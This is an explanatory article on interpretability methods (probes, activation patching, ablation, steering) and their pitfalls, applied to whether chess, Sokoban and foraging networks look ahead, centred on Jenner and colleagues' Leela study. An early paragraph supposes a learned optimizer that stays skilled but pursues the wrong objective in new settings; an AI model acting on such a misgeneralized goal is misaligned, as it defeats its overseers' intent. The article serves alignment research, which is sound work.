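# Reading future moves and plans from neural network activations: what it shows about look-ahead

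## How can a network's future moves be read from its activations, and what could that show?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. A chess network, for example, takes in a board position and returns a probability for every legal move. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The term can refer to a single number or to a vector (an ordered list) of them. Activations depend on the input, while the network's weights are set during training and then stay the same for every input.

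Some activations carry information about moves well beyond the next one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to predict a player's move after its next one from the activations of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used similar classifiers on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. All three groups also altered activations to see whether the play changed. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour.

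Whether a network looks ahead matters beyond games. A network might play well by applying rules of thumb to the current position or by working out what will follow from a move, and the two methods could lead to similar behaviour in familiar positions but very different behaviour in strange ones. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches internally through possibilities and ranks them by an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone can't show whether a system fits this definition, because the definition concerns its internal structure. They worry about a system that stays skilled in a new setting but has the wrong objective. For example, an agent trained only in mazes with red doors might, in a maze with blue doors, navigate expertly to a red object that is not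 a door. If the objective had an identifiable place in the network, people might find it and correct it. John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes roughly this, by finding the internal search process and pointing it at a target we choose. Several commenters on the essay doubted that trained networks would contain such a convenient part, since efficient systems may rely on shortcuts that suit only one goal.

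### Reading and altering activations

A single invented example can illustrate all the methods. A network steers a cart through a warehouse. Before each step, it receives a map and returns a probability for each possible step. The cart stands at a fork between an upper and a lower aisle. The upper aisle is shorter and leads to a second junction, where the cart must turn left or right depending on where its parcel lies. If a crate blocks the way from that junction to the parcel, the cart should take the lower aisle instead. The best step at the fork therefore depends on a later turn.

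Do the activations already contain that later turn while the cart is still at the fork? To find out, researchers run the network on several thousand maps in which the cart takes the upper aisle. Each time they record an activation vector *h* at the fork, and they note which way the cart eventually turned. Then they fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts the turn from *h*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the usual linear form:

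ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here *W* is a table of learned weights with one row for each possible answer, *b* is a learned offset, and *g* converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Suppose *h* has just two numbers, (2, −1), and *b* is zero. If the row for "left" is (1, 0.5) and the row for "right" is (0, 0.5), the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The usual choice of *g*, called softmax, raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives "left" a probability of 88%. The researchers then test the probe on maps they didn't use to fit it.

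The simplicity of the probe matters. The activations also contain a good deal of information about the map, and a sufficiently powerful classifier could work out the route from that by itself. A linear probe can only weigh numbers and add them up, so its success says more about the network and less about the probe. (It is not a complete safeguard, since some future moves are easy to guess from the present position.)

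Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe reads. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a tiny network that adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. It has three internal units. The first holds *i* + *j*, the second holds *i* + *j* + *k*, and the third holds *k*. The output copies the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers *i* + *j* without error, but changing that unit's value would not change the output.

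To learn whether an activation matters, one has to change it. Activation patching does this by borrowing a value from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out a procedure that, for the warehouse, goes as follows:

1. Take a "clean" map on which the way to the parcel is open, and a "corrupted" copy that differs only by a crate in the way.
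2. Run the network on the corrupted map and save its activations.
3. Run it on the clean map, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value and let the rest of the computation proceed from there.
4. Measure how far the probability of the upper aisle has fallen.
5. Repeat for other activations.

A large fall means that the activation carried information that the network needed and that differed between the two maps. The comparison can't detect information the maps share, such as the position of the cart. Patching in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether a single activation is enough to restore the original choice. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can give different results. If either of two components can do the job alone, corrupting one has no effect, while restoring either one brings the behaviour back. If the network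 needs both, corrupting either one disrupts the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

Jenner and colleagues measure such changes in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. At 50%, the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0. From there, a fall of 1.5 multiplies the odds by *e*^−1.5, or about 0.22, which leaves a probability of 0.22/1.22, or about 18%. A fall of 1.88 multiplies the odds by about 0.15, which leaves 13%. The result depends on the starting probability, so even a substantial fall in log odds may not change the move. From 90%, a fall of 1.88 leaves 58%, and the cart would probably still take the upper aisle.

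Ablation is a cruder method. It sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the network performs. One activation vector may encode the later turn, the cart's position and the shape of the walls, and zeroing it removes all three. Zero may also be a value that the rest of the network never receives in normal operation, in which case some of the drop in performance comes from the unusual input rather than from the missing information.

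A finer variant, amnesic probing, removes only what the probe reads. In the example, the rows for "left" and "right" differ only in their first number, so the relevant direction is *w* = (1, 0). The formula

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w* and turns (2, −1) into (0, −1). Both scores are now −0.5, and the probe can do no better than a coin toss. If the network's choice at the fork gets worse too, that is evidence that it was using the erased information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the study that introduced the method, which found that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters to the task.

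An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because networks sometimes contain backup components that do little until another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. That leaves some effect to detect, but an important component can look minor when ablated.

Steering adds something instead of taking it away. Barez and colleagues write it as

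h̃ = h + αv

where *v* is a direction and α sets the strength. Researchers can take *v* from the probe. Subtracting the row for "left" from the row for "right" gives (−1, 0), and with α = 4 the vector (2, −1) becomes (−2, −1). The probe now gives "right" 88%. That proves nothing yet, because the arithmetic guarantees it. The evidence is in what the cart does. If the network carries activations over from turn to turn, as the Sokoban agent does, the cart might go up the upper aisle as before and then turn right. The altered activation would then govern the later turn. Or the cart might take the lower aisle at once, because a right turn at the second junction leads nowhere near the parcel. Only this second result would show that the later turn bears on the present step.

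Steering can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Barez and colleagues note that one added vector may disturb several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use. A sensible control is to add a vector of the same size that is unrelated to the turn, as Bush and colleagues did with probes that had random weights.

### Look-ahead, plan and search

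Researchers use these words in overlapping ways, and some apparent disagreements about the Sokoban agent are only about what the words mean. Look-ahead, the least demanding of the three, means using a representation of later actions or states to choose the present action. The cart's network would qualify if it took the upper aisle because it represented the way beyond the second junction as open, even if it didn't represent a whole route.

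A plan is a represented sequence of future actions, such as "upper aisle, straight on, left". Taufeeque and colleagues count a plan as causally represented if a simple model, such as a linear probe, can extract it from the activations and if modifying the activations changes the agent's actions to match.

Search, as they define it, requires more. The network must generate several possible plans, which may be partial, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. To search, the cart's network would have to represent one route through the upper aisle and another through the lower, and pick the better one.

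Bush and colleagues define planning differently. They say an agent is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Because this definition requires evaluation, their "planning" is close to what Taufeeque and colleagues call "search". So a paper that reports planning and a paper that reports a plan without search may differ more in wording than in data. Jenner and colleagues make the narrowest claim. They report look-ahead along a single line of play, and say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

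### Five claims of increasing strength

It helps to separate five things that someone might mean by saying that a network "thinks ahead". Each needs its own kind of experiment.

1. *A probe can decode the future.* In the warehouse, this means that a probe predicts the later turn from activations at the fork. The experiment is a probe on unseen maps, together with a baseline, such as a probe that receives only the raw map or the activations of an untrained network. Without the baseline, high accuracy may only mean that the turn was easy to guess.

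2. *The decoded representation affects the present choice.* Patching, ablation and steering all bear on this, but patching alone leaves a gap. The activation that matters may encode "there is a crate here" and nothing about a turn. The best case combines the methods: a probe identifies a direction that stands for the later turn, and an intervention along that same direction changes the step at the fork. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming in language models, likewise begins with probes and turns to patching because the probes could not show causal use.

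3. *The network represents several candidates.* Here the probe has to find a route that the cart does not take, alongside the one that it does. Timing is important. If a probe reads the upper route early in the computation and the lower route later, the network may have been revising a single plan. Nor is it enough for a probe to give 60% to one turn and 40% to the other, since that could simply be an uncertain reading of one route. Ideally, an experimenter could alter one candidate and leave the other intact.

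4. *The network evaluates and compares the candidates.* The obvious thing to look for is an activation that tracks how good each route is. The test is then to raise the value of the worse route, without touching the route itself, and see whether the cart switches. Competition between candidates is weaker evidence than it may seem. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe a winner-takes-all mechanism in the Sokoban agent, through which the more strongly activated of two conflicting path segments suppresses the other. Whether that counts as evaluation depends on what makes a segment strong. If strength follows the predicted outcome, it does the work of a value. If it merely reflects which segment started first or has fewer corners, the network is selecting without judging where the routes lead.

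5. *Someone could replace the criterion of evaluation.* This would make the system retargetable: its objective could change while the rest of the machinery stayed the same and worked for the new one. Suppose an experimenter edits whatever marks the parcel as the goal so that it marks a charging point instead. The cart should then find good routes to charging points on many new maps, including maps where the parcel lies in the opposite direction. Steering the cart into a right turn does not come close to this, because the experimenter has supplied the answer and the network has had no new problem to solve.

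## When is a decodable future only a by-product of the present state?

A probe may predict an agent's later move even though the network has computed nothing beyond the next one, which weakens probing as evidence of look-ahead. This can happen when the world is predictable and the agent always responds to the same situation in the same way. Its current situation then determines everything it will do later, so a probe that can read the present state may be able to predict later moves from that alone.

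The same problem arises outside planning. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. The probe may mostly detect which word is present and get the category right because particular words tend to belong to particular categories.

### An agent that follows arrows

An agent in a maze of eight squares could memorise one arrow for each square and, at every step, follow the arrow for the square it is on.

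| 5 → | 8 (exit) | 7 ← |
| :-: | :-: | :-: |
| 4 ↑ | 3 ← | 6 ↑ |
| 1 → | 2 ↑ | (solid) |

Walls separate square 1 from square 4, and square 3 from square 8. An agent that starts on square 1 goes through 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the exit. Another route from 3 to the exit, through 6 and 7, is just as long.

The network's activations are eight numbers, one per square. The number for the agent's present square is 1 and the rest are 0 (a one-hot code). When the agent is on square 1, the activation vector *h* is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

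Now fit a linear probe to predict where the agent will be in three steps. The correct answer is 4 from square 1, 5 from square 2 and 8 from every other square. The probe needs a table *W* with a column for each present square and a row for each answer. It puts a 1 wherever the column's square leads to the row's square in three steps, and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying *W* by *h* picks out the column for the present square, so the probe is right every time. If *T* is the same kind of table for a single step, then

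W = T × T × T

The network takes only one of these steps at a time. *W* includes the other two because the researchers fitted the probe to records of where the agent went.

To test whether the agent's present step depends on a later one, researchers can turn the arrow on square 5 so that it points back to 4. On square 3 the agent still steps to 4, because only the arrow on square 3 determines that step. The agent then moves back and forth between 4 and 5 forever. If the researchers refit the probe to the new records, it will again be right every time.

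A second agent has the same arrows and one extra unit, which is 1 if the arrow on square 5 points to the exit and 0 if it doesn't. On square 3, this agent goes west if the unit is 1 and east if it is 0. In the original maze, the two agents take the same steps, and a probe on their position units gives the same results. If the arrow on square 5 is changed to point the wrong way, the second agent goes east, through squares 6 and 7. Unlike the first agent, it looks ahead, though only at one fork.

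Even an intervention along the probe's own direction can mislead here. When the first agent is on square 1, the probe outputs "4". We can change the output to "5" by subtracting the probe's row for 4 from its row for 5 and adding the result, (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), to the activations. The activations become (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the same as on square 2, so the agent turns north into a wall. The intervention changes the agent's present action, even though the agent represents no future, because the direction that seemed to represent a later location actually represents the present one. A convincing test has to change the later move without changing the present state, as turning the arrow does.

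### What the usual controls rule out

The most direct control is to fit the same kind of probe to the network's raw input. Bush and colleagues did this to measure how well their probes could predict the answers without using the Sokoban agent's activations. The arrow-follower fails this test because its input already gives its square, so a probe on the input is also right every time.

This control can change a conclusion in practice. Bush and colleagues considered the possibility that the agent stores its plan as a list, with an entry for its action one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on up to ten. Probes that received a layer's entire state did predict these actions better than probes on the raw board, but not by much, and they rejected the idea. (Their main probes, which predict what will happen on each square, beat the same baseline by a wide margin.)

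A probe may predict the future better from activations than from the raw input and still rely only on the present state. Suppose the arrow-follower received a camera picture, and its first layers worked out which square it was on. A linear probe might fail on the pixels and succeed on the activations because the network has computed the agent's current position, which requires no look-ahead. A stricter baseline would give the probe the present state in the most convenient form available, such as the one-hot position.

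Probing an untrained network with random weights tests whether the architecture alone makes the answer easy to read, which it often does. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, fitted linear probes for parts of speech to ELMo, an early language model. The probes scored 97.2% and 96.6% on its two trained layers, and 96.3% when an untrained network processed the same word vectors. In the maze, random weights would turn the eight positions into eight different vectors. If each vector has at least eight numbers, a linear probe can almost always match them to any set of answers.

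Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this sort of flexibility. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one "selectivity". A linear probe of ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. In the maze, even a linear probe can memorise a random label for every square, so its selectivity is zero.

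The same experiments show why it helps to limit a probe's size. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. But even a small probe can decode a future that is only a by-product of the present state, as does the maze probe, which has 64 weights and only adds.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for rewarding pure memorisation, because "love" always has the same label in the control task but can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task falls substantially when the probe reads an untrained model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity.

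For questions about the future, I'd want a control that holds the present fixed.

 

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) comes close to this. Its probes separate successful from failed states of a language model, and some positions in the text have higher success rates than others. A probe could therefore score well just by inferring the position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among the states at each position and fitted new probes to the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main layers did better than their controls.

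The equivalent for a game would be to compare occasions when the same position led to different continuations. The maze has no such occasions, since every visit to square 1 has the same future. Sokoban has no randomness either. If the agent always picks its most probable move, its future follows from the board and its own memory, so a probe can't find anything about the future that the present doesn't already determine. But it can show that the network has put this information into an easily readable form. That is more impressive in Sokoban than in the maze, because a table of 64 weights couldn't solve Sokoban.

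None of these controls shows use, and the gap can be wide in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' locations, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the activations at those locations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Probes alone would have pointed to the wrong layer. (In language models, a related question is whether the network prepared information about a later word or merely carries it incidentally.)

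### Where interventions go wrong

An intervention can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. When the arrow-follower is on square 2, the probe reads "5". We can change this to "8" by adding the probe's row for 8 to the activations and subtracting its row for 5. Six squares lead to 8, so the activations become (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), as if the agent stood on six squares at once. We can therefore learn little from its next move about how it normally chooses a step.

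Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching can produce unnatural states. If a pair of activations always stays within a circle of radius *r*, patching the first number from the state (*r*, 0) into the state (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is 41% further from the centre than any natural state can be. They also found unnatural states in practice with all three common methods they tested.

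Such states are sometimes harmless, because later layers may ignore the direction in which they are unusual. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes' activations makes the network classify one B input as A, but only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. The intervention therefore produces the expected result without showing how the network normally tells A from B.

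Patching along a single direction can similarly activate an unused path. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden units (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so the network in effect copies *x* through the third. Patching from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used a difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one, so the direction only appears to have carried the input.

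Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences that the model must complete with one of two names. Patching one whole layer slightly raised the log odds of the correct name over the other, while patching a single learned direction within that layer cut them by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't reach later layers, the cut shrank to 13.5%.

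Here the researchers had trained the direction to change the output, and this kind of training can exaggerate an effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measure such effects against that of patching the whole state. Just before the output, replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model completing film reviews, replacing one learned direction in that state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. The effects of the parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have moved the answer in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to produce a larger one.

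In a study of look-ahead, a vector that acts directly on the output can be mistaken for one that changes the plan. Suppose a vector only raises the score of "east". On square 3 it sends the second maze agent east, just as setting the agent's extra unit to 0 does. Comparing it with a random vector of the same size wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a random vector is unlikely to favour "east" as strongly. Testing the vector on square 2 would reveal it. The correct step there is north whichever way the arrow on square 5 points, so the extra unit has no influence, but the vector still sends the agent east into the solid corner.

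Backup components also make ablation results harder to interpret, because they can compensate for the component that was removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this compensation across several model families and sizes. It was generally incomplete and varied considerably between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. The size of an ablation's effect is therefore only a rough guide to how much a component normally contributes.

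### Decoding the future position of a foraging agent

A study of foraging agents shows how hard it is to interpret decoding without intervention. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (NeurIPS, 2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues trained agents in ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares. Each agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food runs out locally, so the agent has to remember several places and return to them. The agents are model-free, meaning they have no separate component for predicting how the world will change. Each has a recurrent network with 512 hidden units, which carries information from one step to the next.

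The training included an extra task. Besides choosing actions, the network had to output its current position relative to its starting point.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the 512 hidden numbers at each step and used linear decoders to predict the agent's position a given number of steps ahead or back. They fitted a separate decoder for each interval using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They fitted the decoders to the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. Their baseline was the error implied by the agent's average displacement.

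For position relative to the starting point, the decoders beat this baseline up to 50–100 steps into the future and equally far into the past. Their predictions of position relative to the agent itself stayed at chance. Accuracy improved as the agents trained, and a single decoder worked across many arenas. In a later summary of the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the result "a strong indicator of planning".

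The by-product explanation fits much of this evidence. An agent's present position reveals a lot about where it will be in 50 steps, especially as these agents spent about a quarter of their time asleep and unable to move. The study doesn't compare its decoders with the natural baseline, a decoder that receives the agent's true present position. And when the researchers trained agents without the extra task of reporting their present position, decoding of the future fell to chance.

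The failure to decode future position relative to the agent supports the same conclusion, since the agent's present position doesn't provide that information. This evidence isn't decisive, because the study also describes these coordinates as relative to the direction of the agent's body, and a linear decoder might struggle with the rotation.

The decoders for past and future positions relied on overlapping sets of units, but the overlap shrank at longer intervals. This is harder to explain by present position alone, because two decoders that read only the present position should use the same units. Other facts about the present could account for the difference, such as the agent's direction of travel or the location of a food patch it remembers.

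In their ablations, Simmons-Edler and colleagues changed how they built or trained the agents, for example by removing the recurrent memory or the extra task, but they did not intervene on the decoded future. Agents trained without the extra task did worse in large arenas, although they moved in much the same way. This shows that learning to track position is useful, but not that the agents choose a step by representing where they will be 50 steps later. One could test that by altering the hidden state so that the decoded future position changes while the decoded present position stays the same, and then checking whether the agent heads towards the new place.

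## Does Leela represent and use the moves it will play later?

The foraging study only decoded a future position, but Jenner and colleagues decoded future moves in a chess network and also altered the activations connected with them. The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an engine that normally uses the network's outputs to guide an external search towards promising moves and replies. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without this search, so it processes a board only once to choose a move. A bot that plays this way, with a slightly smaller network, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

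One of their puzzles serves as an example throughout. White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. (Letters name the columns of the board and numbers the rows.) Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7, which opens the h-column. White's rook then goes from d4 to h4 and checkmates the king on h8. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the knight move is the 1st, the capture is the 2nd and the rook move is the 3rd. Without the rook move, the knight move just loses a knight. Does Leela choose the knight move because it represents the rook move?

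### How Leela computes a move

Leela is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. While a language model has an activation vector for each word or word fragment, Leela has a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. At the input, a square's vector encodes little more than the square's location and which piece is on it. Later layers add information from the rest of the board.

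Attention heads do this mixing. Leela has 24 in each layer, or 360 in all. For each square, a head computes 64 weights that add up to 1, one for every square it could draw information from. It then adds the weighted mixture of that information to the receiving square's vector. So for any board, a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and researchers can look up how strongly g6 draws on h4.

After the last layer, the network turns each square's vector into two new ones, **a** for its role as the start of a move and **b** for its role as the end. The score of a move from square *s* to square *t* is

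score(s → t) = **a**ₛ · **b**ₜ

and a softmax over the legal moves converts the scores into probabilities. The score for the knight move therefore depends only on the final vectors of the knight's square and g6. If something about h4 is to raise that score, the attention layers have to bring it to one of those two squares first. This feature of the design led Jenner and colleagues to guess that Leela also represents later moves on the squares where they start or end.

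Leela's training gives it a reason to look ahead. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe it, the engine plays games against itself and runs a search at every position. The search visits a move more often if the network favours it or if the positions after it look good. If *N*(m) is the number of visits to move *m*, and *p*(m) is the probability the network gives it, training minimises

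−Σ π(m) log p(m), where π(m) = N(m) / Σ N

For instance, if the search spends 760 of 800 visits on the knight move, the network's target for that move is 95%. (The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network.) Leela therefore learned to match, in a single pass, the results of a search that looks ahead. But the target contains only shares for the moves available now, so it doesn't reward Leela for representing the rook move.

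Leela normally receives the last eight board states, so altering a board would mean inventing a history for it. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network to behave the same with or without the history, and it lost no strength.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Strong players choose many moves without calculating, and Leela might too. To find positions where look-ahead was likely to matter, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and a recorded principal variation. They then used a much weaker chess network, Little Demon 2, with 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

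- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of them at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes easy puzzles. In the example, this means Little Demon 2 doesn't find the rook mate even after the pawn has taken the knight. The second is there because if Leela gets a puzzle wrong, nobody knows which line to look for in its activations. The third makes the reply predictable, so there is one definite 3rd move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

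In the post announcing the work, Jenner and colleagues say that their tests on unfiltered puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, and that the results became cleaner as soon as they discarded puzzles the weaker network could solve. These early results influenced their decision to filter, though they chose the thresholds by looking at puzzles, not by tuning them to the results. The mechanisms also seemed much less common in random positions. The evidence is therefore about hard tactical positions, but much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

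For patching, each puzzle also needed a corrupted board. When the researchers took activations from an unrelated puzzle, too many parts of the network seemed important for the test to locate anything. They needed a small change that ruins the winning move for a reason a weak player would miss. Their program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate if Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while Little Demon 2's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2 (for example, from 5% to 4.1%). It also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often let the player capture a queen for free. It then chose the remaining candidate that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

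In the example, the change is on h6. The rook has to cross that square to get from h4 to h8 and give check, so a piece there blocks it and the knight sacrifice fails. The change should have little effect on a network that doesn't take the rook's check into account.

### The importance of h4

Jenner and colleagues patched the activations for one square in one layer at a time, from the corrupted board into the clean one, and measured how much the log odds of the winning move fell.

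In the early layers, h6 mattered most, as it had to, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, g6 mattered most, as expected, because the network computes the knight move's score from that square. In the middle layers, h4 mattered most, which nothing in the architecture requires. The contents of h4 are the same on both boards, so its vector can differ only because the network has brought information there from elsewhere.

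The same pattern held on average across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of the 61 squares turned out to matter most, while the 3rd move's target square was fixed in advance.

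Individual puzzles varied a lot around the average. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some puzzles showed no effect even after the filtering. The researchers looked at some of these and could usually explain why the effect was missing, though Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers. Where an effect appeared, it was often large.

Two results are evidence against an explanation of h4's importance that doesn't involve look-ahead. In many puzzles the piece could move to the 3rd target square right away. If patching that square made the immediate move look better, the probability of the winning move would fall simply because the probabilities have to add up to 1. But then the effect should be strongest in the last layers, where the network computes its scores, and it fades there instead. Patching also lowered Leela's separate estimate of its chance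 of winning, which the network doesn't divide among moves.

The content of the vector on h4 is harder to establish. It might encode that the rook will move there, or only that a rook there would attack the king. Patching replaces the whole vector, so it can't distinguish between them. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) shows how misleading a label can be in another chess transformer that plays without search. The paper identifies a direction that encodes pins (a pinned piece can't move without exposing its king) and shows that patching along it changed the network's evaluation of positions. But patches of the same size had a larger effect along a nearly perpendicular direction, which encodes the broader fact that a king stands in line with a rook, bishop or queen. The recommended move rarely changed in either case. Jenner and colleagues' comparison with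 61 other squares is good evidence that the location matters, but it doesn't establish what the network stores there.

The location does fit later work on BT4, a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the network's layers with simpler, easier-to-interpret components. They found that the information critical to a move gathers, layer by layer, on the move's starting and ending squares. In the older network, the starting squares seem to matter much less for both the first and third moves, and Jenner and colleagues don't know why.

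### How information gets from h4 to g6

If Leela uses what it stores on h4 to choose the knight move, some part of the network has to carry that information to g6. To find that part, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn. Patching one head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than patching any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that controls how much information moves from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example).

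They then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The whole network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each board, so such a large effect from one weight is remarkable. The timing also fits, since the 3rd target square is most important around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st target square becomes more important after layer 12.

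This experiment is more specific than patching h4. It leaves the vector on h4 unchanged and removes only what g6 receives from it through one head, so the effect doesn't come from directly improving a rival move to h4. But in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5. Other heads may carry the same information or compensate for its loss.

Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that compute what a later move would achieve. They found 29 "rook heads", whose weights concentrate on the squares a rook could reach from a given square, along with 27 "bishop heads" and 22 "knight heads". The rook heads would be a natural way for Leela to compute what a rook would attack from h4, for example.

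To test this, the researchers stopped other squares from drawing on the 3rd target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the 3rd move. For a rook on h4, this means setting 63 weights to zero in each of the 29 rook heads. They left the weight between h4 and d4 intact so that the network could still represent the rook move, but not its consequences. The example puzzle ends with the rook move, so it only illustrates the procedure. The experiment used puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move.

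In 60% of them, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or with a random square, had little effect. The effect therefore depends on both the piece the heads track and the square they draw on.

The control with a random square is lenient, though, because most squares have no part in the tactic. A stricter control would use a square that is important in the current position but isn't the target of a later move. Jenner and colleagues also accept that piece heads probably serve many purposes related to the current position, such as determining which pieces are defended. In BT4, Lin and colleagues found attention features that track where a player's bishop can currently move. In 98.7% of its activations, one of these features was on a square the bishop could reach.

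### Decoding the rook move

The head L12H12 also suggested a design for a probe. An attention head computes its weights by comparing the vectors of two squares, and L12H12 often gives a large weight to the pair g6 and h4. So Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that makes the same kind of comparison. It takes the vector **h** of the square where the 1st move lands, here g6, and estimates the probability that the 3rd move will land on square *y*:

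P(y) = softmax over y of [(U**h**_y) · (V**h**_g6) + c]

*U* and *V* are learned tables that each reduce a vector from 768 numbers to 32, the size that Leela's own heads use. The learned constant *c* is the same for every square, so it cancels out in the softmax. Suppose the tables instead reduced each vector to just two numbers, with V**h**_g6 equal to (2, 1) and U**h**_y equal to (1.5, 1) for h4 and (−1, 0) for a1. Then h4 would score 4 and a1 would score −2, so the probe would give h4 about 400 times the probability of a1 (*e*⁶). The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two vectors separately.

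A second probe of the same form takes the predicted target square and finds where the piece comes from, here d4.

The researchers fitted the probes to 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe found the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe fitted to a copy of Leela with random weights found it in 15%. Guessing one of the 64 squares at random would succeed less than 2% of the time.

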